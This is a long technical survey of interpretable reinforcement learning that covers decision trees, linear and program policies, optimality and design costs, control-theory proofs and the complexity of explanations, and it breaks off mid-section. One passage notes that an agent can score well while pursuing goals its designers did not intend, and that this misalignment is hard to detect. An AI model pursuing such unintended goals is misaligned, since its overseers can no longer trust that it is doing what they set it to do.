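# Interpretable reinforcement learning in continuous and high-dimensional tasks: what it costs in performance and design effort

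## What makes a policy interpretable and how its cost is defined

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. The agent learns a policy, a rule that maps what it observes to the action it takes. Most researchers now use neural networks as policies, and these have matched or beaten people at several games and learned to control simulated robots. But a network encodes its rule in thousands or millions of numbers that nobody can follow by eye. Researchers in interpretable reinforcement learning try to produce policies that people can read, such as a short equation or a small decision tree. The central practical question is how much worse a readable policy performs and how much extra work it takes to produce.

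### States, actions and return

The usual mathematical model of such a task is the Markov decision process. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) defines it as a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function that gives a number for each action in each state, and a transition function that gives the probability of every possible next state. A deterministic policy π assigns one action to each state, and a stochastic policy assigns probabilities to the actions. The agent aims to maximise its expected return, which is the expected total reward over an episode. Many studies discount later rewards by multiplying the reward at step t by γ^t, with γ slightly below 1.

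HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot that runs in a vertical plane, is one of the most common test tasks. The *Half Cheetah* page in the documentation of Gymnasium, a standard library of such tasks, lists what a policy receives and returns. The state has 17 real numbers: the height and tilt of the body, the angles of six joints (thigh, shin and foot on the back and front legs), and nine velocities. Every 0.05 seconds of simulated time, the policy produces an action made up of six real numbers between −1 and 1, one torque for each joint. The reward for a step is the forward speed in metres per second minus 0.1 times the sum of the squared torques, and an episode runs for 1,000 steps. Since the torque penalty cannot exceed 0.6 per step, a return of 5,000 means the robot averaged between 5.0 and 5.6 metres per second for 50 seconds.

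HalfCheetah is a continuous control task because its actions are real numbers. CartPole, in which a cart has to keep a hinged pole upright, has discrete actions. *MoËT* (2019) describes the CartPole state as four variables (the position and velocity of the cart, and the angle and angular velocity of the pole). The controller can only push left or right, so a policy needs to divide the states into two regions. A HalfCheetah policy has to choose a bounded real number for each of six joints. Even if each joint were limited to three values, there would be 729 possible actions.

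A policy with a fixed set of outputs can earn full reward on a continuous task and still behave differently from a smooth one. Al-Tamari (2026), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation*, trained a neural network to balance an inverted pendulum with a real-valued torque, then fitted a shallow decision tree to imitate it. The tree performed as well as the network, but its torque jumped between extremes at high frequency (bang-bang control), and the pendulum settled into a small steady oscillation. This behavior would harm a real motor, but the return does not reflect it.

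### Readable policies and explanations after the fact

*A Survey on Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Glanois, Weng and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two ways to make an agent's behaviour understandable. It treats interpretability as a property of the model itself and explainability as an operation that someone performs on a finished model, usually with the help of a proxy model. If a policy is intrinsically interpretable, a person can read the actual rule that controls the agent. A post-hoc explanation describes a policy that remains unreadable. For example, a saliency map highlights the inputs that most influenced a decision.

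Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, makes the best-known case against relying on explanations. She points out that an explanation cannot match the original model everywhere, because then it could replace the model. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and the user does not know when. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, is more lenient, noting that people's explanations of their own decisions are often useful even though they do not reveal how the brain works.

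Distillation trains a simple student policy to imitate a trained network, and it can produce either an intrinsically interpretable policy or a post-hoc explanation. *ReShap* (2026) follows the common method of running the trained network for many episodes, recording each state and the network's action, and fitting a decision tree or a linear model to the records. If the engineer discards the network and lets the tree control the robot, the tree is an intrinsically interpretable policy, and its return reflects any mistakes it makes. If the network stays in control and the tree only describes it, the tree is a post-hoc explanation and Rudin's objection applies in full.

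### The main forms of policy

The examples below control the same cart and pole. All except the logic rules apply a real-valued force F instead of one of the two fixed pushes. The cart has position x and velocity v, and the pole has lean θ and angular velocity ω, with rightward values positive. The coefficients are invented for illustration.

```
Linear map          F = 30·θ + 8·ω
                        + 1·x + 2·v

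Axis-aligned tree   if θ > 0:   F = +10
                    otherwise:  F = −10

Oblique tree        if θ + 0.3·ω > 0:  F = +10
                    otherwise:         F = −10

Equation            F = 35·sin(θ) + 8·ω
                        + 0.5·v·|v|

Program             lean_soon = θ + 0.2·ω
                    F = 40·lean_soon if |lean_soon| > 0.05 else 2·v

Logic rules         push_right if leaning_right and not swinging_left
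                    push_left  if leaning_left and not swinging_right

Neural network      h = tanh(W1·[x, v, θ, ω] + b1)
                    F = W2·h + b2
```

Each weight in a linear map gives the effect of one variable on the action, and that effect is the same in every state. A tree divides the states into regions and normally outputs one constant action in each. The axis-aligned tree above ignores how fast the pole is swinging. To account for lean and swing together, it would have to approximate a slanted boundary with a staircase of single-variable tests. The oblique tree draws the slanted boundary with one test, but the reader has to interpret a weighted sum, which on HalfCheetah can involve all 17 variables. *ORCAID* (2026) uses oblique rules to interpret neural policies with continuous actions.

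An equation can represent nonlinear relationships, unlike a linear map. A program can also define intermediate variables, branch, loop and store memory. Logic rules read almost like English, but a person or another procedure must first define what counts as "leaning_right". *Learning Symbolic Rules for Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), for example, learns policies as rules in first-order logic.

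The neural network also fits on two lines, but the matrices W1 and W2 contain its rule, so the length of the notation is a poor measure of its complexity. For HalfCheetah, a network with two hidden layers of 256 units has about 72,000 parameters, while a linear map has 102 weights. Gymnasium lists 348 state values and 17 action torques for Humanoid, a simulated walking figure, so even a linear map needs 5,916 weights.

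Researchers have studied decision trees and rules more than programs and equations. In the literature up to 2024, Saulières counted 17 works that imitate an opaque policy with a decision tree, five that do so with a program and two with an equation. Among works that train a readable policy from the start, 12 use rules, 10 use trees, four use equations and three use programs. The largest group of these, with 20 works, uses hierarchical policies, in which a high-level policy selects among simpler ones for sub-tasks.

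### How large a policy can a person read?

Lipton uses "simulatability" to mean that a person can take the input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the output. Ten years later, *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still uses this notion to decide which models count as transparent.

Lipton noticed that the notion has two senses, one based on the work of computing a single output and the other on the size of the whole model. The two hardly differ for a linear map, since each action uses every weight. For a tree, the difference grows quickly with depth, because finding one action means following a single path from the root to a leaf, while each extra level can double the number of leaves. A full tree of depth 10 gives its action after ten comparisons, but understanding what the policy does in general means reading 1,023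 tests and 1,024 leaves.

By comparison, a very small neural network with four inputs, two hidden units and one output has 13 parameters. Working out one action takes ten multiplications, some additions and two tanh values, which is more tedious than ten comparisons but possible with a pocket calculator. Lipton concluded that deep trees and unwieldy rule lists can be less transparent than compact networks, and that no class of model is interpretable by its form alone. Glanois and colleagues say the same about policies. A policy's size limits how much of it a person can take in, but someone who reads all 13 numbers may still not understand the network, because each hidden unit mixes all four inputs.

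Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, distilled neural policies into trees of up to 1,024 leaves and then looked for branches to remove, arguing that policies have to be "compact enough to read and simulate, not only explicit in form". They measured compactness by counting leaves, which is one of several numerical proxies for simulatability. Only user studies can show whether such proxies track what people understand.

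The inputs to an interpretable policy also have to make sense to people. Lipton calls a model decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. A two-level tree that tests the brightness of two pixels fails this condition, even though it is short. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Research Community in Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, therefore ask for policies that take objects as inputs when the observation is an image. They also regard the lack of agreed definitions as the field's biggest challenge. There is still no accepted size at which a policy stops being readable, so each study sets its own limit.

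### Why people want readable policies

One motive for interpretability is verification, the mathematical proof that a controller will never do some particular thing. In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) introduced VIPER, which trains a decision tree to imitate a neural network and gives most weight to the states where a wrong action would lose the most reward. They applied it to a toy version of Pong, with a paddle at the bottom of the screen and walls elsewhere. The tree takes one fixed action in each region of states, and the ball moves in straight lines between bounces, so the game can be written as linear inequalities. Using these, a solver found a starting position from which the paddle misses the ball, and making the paddle slightly longer removed the flaw.

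Their trees had fewer than 1,000 nodes, which is small enough for a solver to verify but far too large for a person to take in. A policy can therefore be verifiable without being readable in Lipton's stricter sense.

Finding wrong goals requires a human reader. An agent can score well in training while pursuing something other than what its designers intended, and Kohler and colleagues note that such misalignments can be difficult to identify. In a medical example from Lipton, a model trained to predict deaths from pneumonia assigned lower risk to patients who also had asthma. This matched the hospital records, because those patients had received more aggressive treatment. If doctors had used the model to decide whom to treat first, asthma patients would have lost the treatment that had lowered their risk. Testing the model on more records from the same hospitals would not have revealed the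 problem, but a doctor who read the rule would probably have objected at once.

Accountability is the third common reason. Glanois and colleagues ask who is responsible when an autonomous system causes an accident. Rudin discusses COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to predict reoffending, which requires more than 130 factors. If 1% of entries contained a typing error, more than half of questionnaires would have at least one mistake, and a defendant could hardly discover it. On data from one Florida county, a three-line rule list that used only age, sex and prior offences was about as accurate as COMPAS. Rudin proposes that for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box when an interpretable model performs equally well. To apply such a rule to a controller, a regulator would have to know how much less return the interpretable version earns.

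### The optimality cost and its two parts

Write J(π) for the expected return of policy π. Let π* be the best policy of any form, let π_C be the best policy within some interpretable class C (trees of depth three, say), and let π̂ be the policy that training actually delivers. The optimality cost is the return lost by using π̂ in place of π*, and it splits into two parts, neither of which can be negative:

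```
J(π*) − J(π̂)  =  [J(π*) − J(π_C)]  +  [J(π_C) − J(π̂)]
                  representation gap     training gap
```

The representation gap is the performance lost because the policy class cannot express a better policy. Only a larger or different class can reduce this loss. The training gap is the further loss when the algorithm fails to find the best policy in the class, and a better algorithm might recover all of it.

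Actual values for both parts are available for some small problems. In *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, Vos and Verwer (2023) expressed the search for the best tree of a given size as a mixed-integer linear program, a type of optimisation problem for which a solver can prove that no better solution exists. They compared the resulting depth-three trees with VIPER's on 13 tasks, scaling returns so that a random policy scores 0 and the best possible policy scores 1. The tasks included Frozenlake, where the agent must cross a slippery grid without falling into holes, and XOR, where the right action depends on two coordinates together and cannot be determined from either one alone.

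| Task | Best depth-three tree | VIPER's tree | Representation gap | Training gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozenlake, 4×4 grid | 0.96 | 0.67 | 0.04 | 0.29 |
| XOR | 1.00 | 0.34 | 0 | 0.66 |
| Frozenlake, 12×12 grid | at least 0.68 | 0.19 | at most 0.32 | at least 0.49 |

On the 4×4 grid, VIPER's tree loses a third of the available return, while the middle policy, a tree of the same depth, loses only 4%. Without this comparison, one would wrongly conclude that small trees are a poor fit for the task. On the 12×12 grid, the solver reached its two-hour limit without a proof, so the table gives only bounds. The solver's trees came close to the best possible return on eight of the 13 tasks.

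This calculation is impossible on HalfCheetah because it needs a complete table of transition probabilities, and HalfCheetah's states form a continuum. The largest of the 13 tasks has only 2,424 states. Since neither J(π*) nor J(π_C) is known for HalfCheetah, researchers usually use the return of a trained neural network as the reference instead. Ringer and Tokic report 8,898 for their HalfCheetah network and 5,023 for the tree they distilled from it, a loss of 3,875, or 44%. They suspect that the limit of 1,024 leaves caused the loss, which would make it mostly a representation gap. But their experiment cannot rule out that imitation missed a much better tree of the same size. Rudin writes that, for logical models in general, it is hard to tell whether the algorithm or the model class is the problem when the algorithm does not aim for the optimum.

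A neural network is also an imperfect stand-in for π*. On LunarLander, where the agent lands a small spacecraft, Ringer and Tokic's tree scored 233 and the network it had learned from scored 149. That network was far from the best policy, so measuring against it would give a negative cost of interpretability, which is impossible under the definition.

### Design cost

The cost of an interpretable policy includes design cost as well as any loss of return. Design cost is the human and computing work of choosing features, structure and search method. Rudin thinks the supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is often a myth, but grants that interpretable models can take significant computing effort and expertise. Someone has to decide what readable means in the domain and construct meaningful features. The search problem is also harder, because the designer has added constraints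 and, for trees and rules, lost the smooth gradients that make neural networks convenient to train.

Computing time is easy to measure. Vos and Verwer's solver took about two seconds to find the best depth-three tree for the 4×4 Frozenlake and prove it optimal, and an average of 2,533 seconds for an inventory problem with 101 states and 100 actions. In the worst case, solving time grows exponentially with problem size.

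The design cost is harder to see in a results table. Al-Tamari's pendulum tree matched its teacher with the help of a custom feature that encodes some of the physics. *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026), which learns programs for scheduling jobs, first translates the raw state into concepts that people understand. It proves that deeper programs give stronger policies, but caps their depth at four because people struggle to read large programs. Custom features and concepts like these can lower the optimality cost while raising the design cost, so when a comparison reports only return, readers may attribute gains to a policy's form that came from its features.

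Rudin's evidence that interpretable models often sacrifice little performance comes mainly from prediction on tabular data. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, for instance, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance on a fixed dataset, and the gains came from reading the models and correcting the data. These results cannot be assumed to carry over to robot control, where a policy's action helps determine the next state, so a small error can carry a robot into positions that its training data never covered.

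### The benchmark tasks

Most of the evidence comes from three families of tasks. Classic control consists of small physical problems such as CartPole, MountainCar (an underpowered car that must rock its way out of a valley), Acrobot and Pendulum, and papers often add LunarLander. Their states have two to eight values. Some of these tasks have discrete actions, some have a single real-valued action, and several come in both versions.

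In the MuJoCo tasks, named after the physics simulator that runs them, a simulated robot has to move forward. They include Swimmer, HalfCheetah, Walker2d, Ant and Humanoid. Every action is a vector of real numbers. HalfCheetah's state is mid-sized, and Humanoid's, with 348 values, is at the upper end of the range.

Atari games have discrete joystick actions but are difficult because of their observations. One raw colour frame contains about 100,000 numbers, none of which means anything by itself. Researchers who want readable policies therefore usually replace the frame with a list of objects and their positions, as Bastani and colleagues did for Atari Pong and the OCAtari benchmark does for a range of games. The policy then receives a few dozen meaningful values, but extracting the objects becomes part of the design effort.

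## Proofs about how much return a simple policy must give up

Nobody knows the best possible return on HalfCheetah, so nobody can compute the representation gap there. For some simpler families of problems, researchers have derived the optimal policy, and its form shows how much return a readable policy must give up. The loss is zero in some of these families, but in at least one other, every policy made of a modest number of simple pieces gives up more than 8% of the return.

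### Linear control

The linear-quadratic regulator, from control engineering, is the classic case in which a simple policy gives up no return. The next state is a linear function, Ax + Bu, of the current state x and action u. Each step has a quadratic cost, xᵀQx + uᵀRu, which penalises distance from the target state (zero) and control effort. Minimising the total cost is the same as maximising return with the negative cost as the reward.

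Suppose the controller plans N actions ahead and stacks them in one vector U. Karg and Lucia (2018), in *Efficient Representation and Approximation of Model Predictive Control Laws via Deep Learning*, use the dynamics to eliminate all future states, so that the total cost depends only on U and the current state x. Without limits on states or actions, the best plan is where the slope of the cost is zero:

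```
cost(U)  =  UᵀFU + xᵀGU + xᵀHx
slope    =  2FU + Gᵀx  =  0
best U   =  −½ F⁻¹Gᵀ x
```

Every planned action is therefore a weighted sum of the state variables. Under mild conditions, the weights for the first action converge to fixed values as N grows, and a single linear map is then the best policy of any form. In a one-variable example where the next state is x + u and the cost is u² + (x + u)², the best action is u = −x/2.

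HalfCheetah violates all of this proof's assumptions. Its dynamics are nonlinear because its feet strike the ground, its torques are limited, and its reward increases with speed instead of decreasing with distance from a target. A linear policy may still do well on HalfCheetah, but only experiments can show that.

### Mazes

Mansour, Moshkovitz and Rudin (2022), in *There is no Accuracy-Interpretability Tradeoff in Reinforcement Learning for Mazes*, proved that decision trees need not give up any return in a class of mazes. The agent moves through a d-dimensional grid with k rectangular obstacles, one unit along one axis at a time, and receives a penalty of 1 per step until it reaches the goal. Every such maze has an optimal policy that is an oblique tree, with depth that grows no faster than log k + 2^d.

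In two dimensions, the construction extends the sides of every obstacle into lines across the whole maze and adds a horizontal and a vertical line through the goal. These lines cut the maze into rectangles, each entirely free or entirely blocked. Inside a free rectangle, all routes between two points are equally long if they never double back, and Mansour and his co-authors proved that the agent loses nothing by always leaving through a corner. An ordinary shortest-path algorithm can then compute the distance from each corner to the goal. The tree finds the agent's rectangle by binary search on each coordinate. For each corner of that rectangle, it adds the agent's distance to the corner and the corner's distance to the goal, then sends the agent towards the corner with the smallest sum.

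With ten obstacles there are up to 21 lines in each direction, which make 484 rectangles. Binary search takes about five tests per coordinate and choosing among four corners takes three more, so the agent finds its action after about 13 tests. The policy stays optimal if each move fails with some fixed probability and leaves the agent where it was. Other kinds of noise remain an open problem.

The 2^d term appears because a box in d dimensions has 2^d corners. The term is small for low-dimensional tasks, such as those set in a two-dimensional plane or a warehouse. But HalfCheetah has 17 state variables, and a box in 17 dimensions has 131,072 corners, which makes the guarantee on depth useless in practice.

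### Is the trade-off a myth?

Rudin, who co-wrote the maze proof, applies her claim that the trade-off is a myth to far more than mazes. One of her targets is a chart from DARPA, the American defence research agency, showing accuracy falling smoothly as models become easier to explain. She calls the chart fictional and asks whether comparing a tree algorithm from 1984 with a deep network from 2018 would be a fair way to judge interpretable models.

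*Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) gives another reason to expect good simple models. Many problems may have a large set of models with nearly the same error, which the paper calls the Rashomon set. The larger this set is, the more likely it is to contain an interpretable model. A maze, for example, usually has many optimal policies because many routes are equally short, and some of these policies need far deeper trees than others. Mansour and his co-authors were free to choose one that turns only at corners.

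For policies, Rudin's claim implies that the representation gap is often negligible, but this depends on the problem. *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts* (2020) analyzes cases that show every possible relationship between accuracy and interpretability. Rudin and colleagues acknowledge that there is "almost always a tradeoff of accuracy with sparsity", especially for extremely small models. This does not contradict Rudin's claim, because they do not equate interpretability with small size. For images and other raw data, for instance, they recommend neural networks with understandable intermediate steps over short rules about pixels.

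In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) ask how anyone can be sure that the trees in the maze theorem's proof are interpretable. Mansour and his co-authors measure complexity by depth, which corresponds to the work of finding one action. Reading the whole policy for ten obstacles would mean going through hundreds of rectangles, most with their own comparisons of corners. The theorem establishes that a shallow optimal tree exists, but it doesn't show that a person can understand it.

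### Limits on actions multiply the pieces

Limiting the actions in a linear-quadratic regulator changes the form of the optimal policy. In the one-variable example above, suppose u must lie between −1 and 1. The best action is still −x/2 when x is between −2 and 2, but it is −1 when x is above 2 and +1 when x is below −2. The optimal policy now has three regions, each with its own linear formula.

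Model predictive control is the standard engineering method for such problems. At each step, the controller computes the best sequence of N actions within the limits, applies the first one, and then plans again. In explicit model predictive control, engineers solve this problem in advance for all states and store a formula for each region of states. The result is exactly optimal for the planning problem, and a person can follow each formula.

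The number of regions is the problem. Each planned action may be at its lower limit, at its upper limit or between them, and *On the Sample Complexity of Imitation Learning for Smoothed Model Predictive Control* (2023) explains that each combination of limits in force may require its own formula. With two inputs and 15 planned steps, the input limits alone allow 3³⁰ combinations, or about 200 trillion.

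Most of these combinations never occur. In *Explicit MPC for the constrained zonotope case with low-rank matrix updates*, Mihai, Stoican and colleagues (2025) computed all regions for a system with four state variables and two inputs. They found 365 regions for six planned steps, 2,521 for ten and 7,819 for 15. An extra step nearly doubled the count at the start of this range but added only 17% at the end, so growth in this example was much slower than the worst case. Ten demanding random systems with four or five state variables still had between 5,019 and 57,982 regions. The count also depends on the number of variables. *Explicit Distributed MPC* (2026) reports that the number of regions grew exponentially with the number of coupled subsystems in simulations with two to five of them.

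The thousands of regions in an exact optimal policy would matter little if a short policy performed nearly as well. Karg and Lucia tested several compact substitutes for the exact policy on two systems, each with four state variables. The exact policy has 2,317 regions for the first system, two masses joined by springs, and 1,638 for the second, a pole on a cart. They measured how long each controller took to bring the system to rest, averaged over 10,000 runs.

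| Controller | Masses: memory | Masses: extra time | Pole: memory | Pole: extra time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact regions and formulas | 692 kB | 0% | 445 kB | 0% |
| Fewer regions, refitted formulas | 38 kB | 11% | 137 kB | 127% |
| Polynomial with 256 terms | 2.0 kB | 41% | 2.0 kB | 128% |
| Neural network, six hidden layers | 1.9 kB | 1.5% | 4.8 kB | 3.8% |

A policy with a small fraction of the regions took only 11% longer to settle the masses, but a similar simplification more than doubled the settling time for the pole. The planner minimises a different objective from settling time, so these figures only roughly indicate how much optimality was lost. They also don't rule out better simple policies, because each one tested came from a single fitting procedure.

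The network for the masses has 247 parameters. It can be this small because each layer folds and recombines the pieces made by the previous layer, so the number of pieces can grow exponentially with depth while the number of parameters grows linearly. This reuse also makes the network hard to read, because one weight affects the action in many regions.

Organising the regions into a tree would let a person find the right formula quickly. For 2,317 regions, 12 well-chosen tests could be enough. But Karg and Lucia could not compute such trees with a standard toolbox for plans of three or more steps, so the design effort became prohibitive before the policy was available to read.

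### Simple dynamics with an intricate best policy

In explicit predictive control, a policy has many pieces because the problem has many constraints. Dong, Luo and Ma (2019), in *On the Expressivity of Neural Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built a problem with one state variable, two actions and almost no structure, whose optimal policy still has exponentially many pieces.

The state s is a number between 0 and 1, written here in binary, for example 0.10110. Action 0 doubles the state and drops any whole part, which deletes the first digit after the point and shifts the rest one place to the left. Action 1 does the same and then adds 2^(−H), which raises the digit in place H by one. H is the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), the number of steps over which rewards still count appreciably. The agent receives a reward of 1 whenever the first digit after the point is 1, and a small penalty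 whenever it uses action 1.

With γ = 0.75, H is 4. From the state 0.10110, action 0 leads to 0.0110 and action 1 leads to 0.0111. The new digit 1 reaches the front three steps later and yields a reward worth 0.32 after discounting, which exceeds the 0.21 penalty for action 1. If the fifth digit had already been 1, action 0 would have been better. The optimal policy is to choose action 1 exactly when digit H + 1 is 0.

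That digit flips 2^(H+1) times as s goes from 0 to 1. For H = 4, the policy has 32 pieces. For the common discount factor of 0.99, H is 100 and the policy has about 2.5 × 10³⁰ pieces. A tree that tests s against thresholds would need a leaf for every piece.

Dong et al. proved that even to get 92% of the optimal return, a piecewise linear policy needs a number of pieces that grows exponentially with H. However large the Rashomon set of this problem is, it therefore contains no policy with few pieces. Ordinary neural networks with a fixed number of layers can't reach that return either, unless their width also grows exponentially. Because readable and unreadable policies share this loss, comparing a tree with a network would not reveal it.

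The policy nevertheless has a very short description, since a program can compute the digit directly:

```
action = 1 if floor(2^(H+1) · s) is even else 0
```

A language that includes rounding and powers thus eliminates the large representation gap. The dynamics are also simple, with at most three linear pieces for each action. A planner that has a model of them can find good actions by looking ahead, without storing the policy.

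To check whether an artificial problem like this is a rare exception, the same researchers generated 1,000 random problems with one state variable, dynamics of at most four pieces and a horizon of ten steps. In 8.6% of them, the optimal policy had more than 100 pieces. When they chose dynamics that fluctuate more, 68.7% of the optimal policies had more than 1,000 pieces.

On one of these problems, whose optimal policy has 765 pieces, the researchers trained networks with up to 16,384 hidden units to estimate the value of each action. None came close to the optimum, which the researchers took as evidence that the networks could not represent the solution. This evidence is ambiguous, because a network of that size can easily represent a policy with 765 pieces, so part of the shortfall may come from training. Adding three steps of planning to the trained network brought it close to the best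 possible return.

Dong and colleagues also looked for realistic tasks with this property and found none. The tasks they tried included a version of Humanoid with assigned goals and a robot hand that turns a cube. A large enough network reached the best known performance on each. This suggests that optimal policies for such robots are not as jagged as the digit policy, though a function that a large network can represent may still be far too complex for a small tree.

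### Counting the leaves of a tree

A smooth and very simple policy can also defeat a tree. Let the ideal action be the sum of the state variables,

```
u(x) = x₁ + x₂ + … + x_d,     each xᵢ between −1 and 1
```

so that the largest action is d. A linear policy represents this exactly with d weights, all equal to 1. Now consider an axis-aligned tree with one constant action in each leaf, the form that Kohler, Akrour and Preux (2026), in *Limits of reinforcement learning for decision trees in Markov decision processes*, study. How many leaves does it need to stay within a fraction δ of the maximum, that is, within δd of the right action, in every state?

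Each leaf covers a box. Call the lengths of its sides ℓ₁, …, ℓ_d. Between the lowest corner of the box and the highest, the ideal action rises by ℓ₁ + … + ℓ_d. One constant can be within δd of both extremes only if they are at most 2δd apart, so the sides of the box have an average length of at most 2δ. For a given average, a box has the greatest volume when all its sides are equal. Its volume is therefore at most (2δ)^d. The boxes together must fill the whole cube of states, which has volume 2^d, and so

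```
number of leaves  ≥  2^d / (2δ)^d  =  (1/δ)^d
```

When 1/δ is a whole number, cutting each axis into 1/δ equal intervals achieves this bound exactly. For a tolerance of 10% (δ = 0.1), the results are:

| State variables | Weights in a linear policy | Leaves in an axis-aligned tree |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 100 |
| 4 | 4 | 10,000 |
| 17 | 17 | 10¹⁷ |

Any tree with 10¹⁷ leaves has a depth of at least 57. A person could conceivably follow one path of 57 tests, but nobody could store the whole tree, let alone read it. If the tree were capped at 1,024 leaves, its action in some state would be wrong by at least 66% of the maximum action.

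The combination of single-variable tests and constant actions causes this problem. An oblique tree can test the sum x₁ + … + x_d directly, so ten leaves are enough in any number of dimensions. A tree with a linear formula in each leaf needs only one leaf. With either alternative, however, the reader has to interpret weighted sums of 17 variables.

The count is a worst case because it assumes the policy must be accurate in every corner of the cube. An engineer who accepted errors in some states could use fewer leaves. If the 17 variables are spread evenly and independently over their ranges, large positive and negative values mostly cancel, so a single leaf that always outputs 0 would be within tolerance in about half of all states.

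A working controller visits an even smaller set of states. A running robot repeats roughly the same stride, so its joint angles and velocities vary together and its states stay near a loop in the 17-dimensional space. If all 17 variables were always equal, to take an extreme case, the ideal action would be 17x₁, and a tree with ten leaves that tested only x₁ would meet the tolerance. The number of leaves needed depends on how many independent ways the visited states can vary, which may be far fewer than the number of variables.

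Distillation can take advantage of this. In one common procedure, which Kohler and colleagues use, the student controls the robot while the teacher supplies the correct action for each state that comes up, so the student's leaves cover the states it actually reaches. Training does not constrain the tree elsewhere, and a push that knocks the robot out of its stride may take it into a region where the tree's action is poor. Errors in the action also do not necessarily lower the return. The pendulum, for example, balanced equally well with jerky torques. The formula (1/δ)^d therefore explains why trees could struggle in continuous control, but the number of leaves a HalfCheetah tree needs can only be found by measurement.

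### How hard is it to answer questions about a policy?

Even someone who has the full policy usually wants answers to specific questions, such as what would have changed a decision. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares kinds of models by how much computation such answers take. For a given question, one kind of model counts as more interpretable than another if answering the question for that kind falls in an easier complexity class.

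Their models take yes-or-no inputs and give a yes-or-no output. For example, a cart controller might receive facts such as "leaning right" and decide whether to push right. In the table below, "polynomial" means that an algorithm can answer the question in time that grows no faster than a power of the model's size. No such algorithm exists for the NP-complete and coNP-complete problems unless P equals NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Most also believe Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems and #P-complete counting problems are harder still.

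| Question | Decision tree | Linear model | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest number of inputs to flip to change the action? | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete |
| Do these particular inputs settle the action, whatever the others are? | polynomial | polynomial | coNP-complete |
| What is the smallest set of inputs that settles the action? | NP-complete | polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
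| With some inputs fixed, how many states lead to this action? | polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

The easy entries have simple algorithms. One can change a linear model's decision by flipping inputs in order of how strongly they support it, strongest first. To count the states that lead to an action in a tree with n inputs, one adds up the states at each leaf for that action, where a leaf that follows m tests accounts for 2^(n−m) states. Networks are hard because they can represent any logic circuit, so a general method for answering questions about them would also solve hard problems in logic.

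Networks are never easier than the other two classes, which agrees with common opinion. Neither trees nor linear models are easier overall. A linear model makes it easy to find the shortest sufficient reason for an action, while a tree makes it easy to count. The linear model's weakness at counting is mild because, as Barceló and his co-authors also proved, an efficient algorithm can approximate the count as closely as desired. No such algorithm exists for networks under standard assumptions. *Even-if Explanations* (2024) shows that it is also easier for trees and linear models than for networks to determine how much of the input could change without altering the decision.

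Barceló and colleagues do not present this as the definitive notion of interpretability. Their results are about the worst case, so a particular small network may still be easy to analyse. They also describe what is hard for computers, which can count the leaves of a tree far too large for any person to work through.

The main caveat for control is that running times depend on the size of the model. A polynomial-time algorithm that is fast on a tree with 100 leaves is too slow to use on one with 10¹⁷. A tree can therefore lose the advantage shown in the table when it needs exponentially more space than a network to represent the same policy.

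A tree's action can be harder to explain when the explanation must respect the physics of the task. The table counts every combination of inputs, including impossible ones, such as a robot whose foot is both on the ground and high in the air. Excluding these requires a model of which states are realistic, and that model is often a neural network. *Hard to Explain* (2024) proves that, for a broad range of questions, the network then determines the overall complexity, so explaining the tree's action is as hard as explaining a network's.

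## Why decision trees are hard to train directly from reward

Even when a good small tree exists, it can be hard to find. Neural networks learn by following gradients, but this does not work for an ordinary decision tree because moving a threshold slightly usually changes no action. When the threshold does pass a state, the action there flips. Most researchers therefore rely on distillation.

The tree that copies a good policy most closely does not always earn the most reward. Vos and Verwer traced VIPER's poor result on the 12×12 Frozenlake to leaves that control the right-hand side of the grid. The teacher often visits that side, but the small tree never reaches it and has too few leaves left to avoid the holes on the left.

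In *Limits of reinforcement learning for decision trees in Markov decision processes*, Kohler and colleagues show a similar failure in a grid of only four cells:

```
            x ≤ 1           x > 1
y > 1     top left        top right
y ≤ 1     bottom left     GOAL

optimal tree:   if x ≤ 1:   go right
                otherwise:  go down
```

The agent starts in a random cell and can move in four directions. Once it reaches the goal it stays there, and every further action earns 1, while all other moves earn 0. A tree with one test and two leaves is optimal. But every action is equally good at the goal, so an optimal teacher may well go left there. That teacher uses three different actions, so a tree with two leaves cannot copy it. When Kohler and colleagues broke the teacher's ties at random, VIPER almost always found an optimal tree. When they broke ties by the order of the actions in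 a list, the teacher usually went left at the goal and imitation succeeded less often.

### A task whose solutions are trees

*Iterative Bounding MDPs* (Topin, Milani and colleagues, 2021) proposed a way to train trees on reward without a teacher. It wraps the original task in a larger one, called an iterative bounding decision process, where the agent can either take an action from the original task or test a feature of the state. The agent keeps an interval for each state variable to record what its tests have established so far.

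```
state        s = (s₁, …, s_p), plus an interval [Lⱼ, Uⱼ] for each variable
actions      the real actions, plus tests of the form "is sⱼ ≤ v?"
reward       real action:  the reward of the original task
             test:         a fixed number ζ
transition   test:         s stays the same
                           if sⱼ ≤ v, Uⱼ becomes min(Uⱼ, v)
                           if sⱼ > v, Lⱼ becomes max(Lⱼ, v)
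             real action:  s changes as in the original task
                           all intervals return to their full range
```

Suppose the agent is in the top left cell of the grid, where both coordinates run from 0 to 2. Its intervals for x and y both start at [0, 2]. It tests whether x ≤ 1, receives ζ, and the interval for x shrinks to [0, 1]. It then moves right, and both intervals go back to [0, 2]. It tests x again, the interval for x shrinks to [1, 2], and the agent moves down to the goal.

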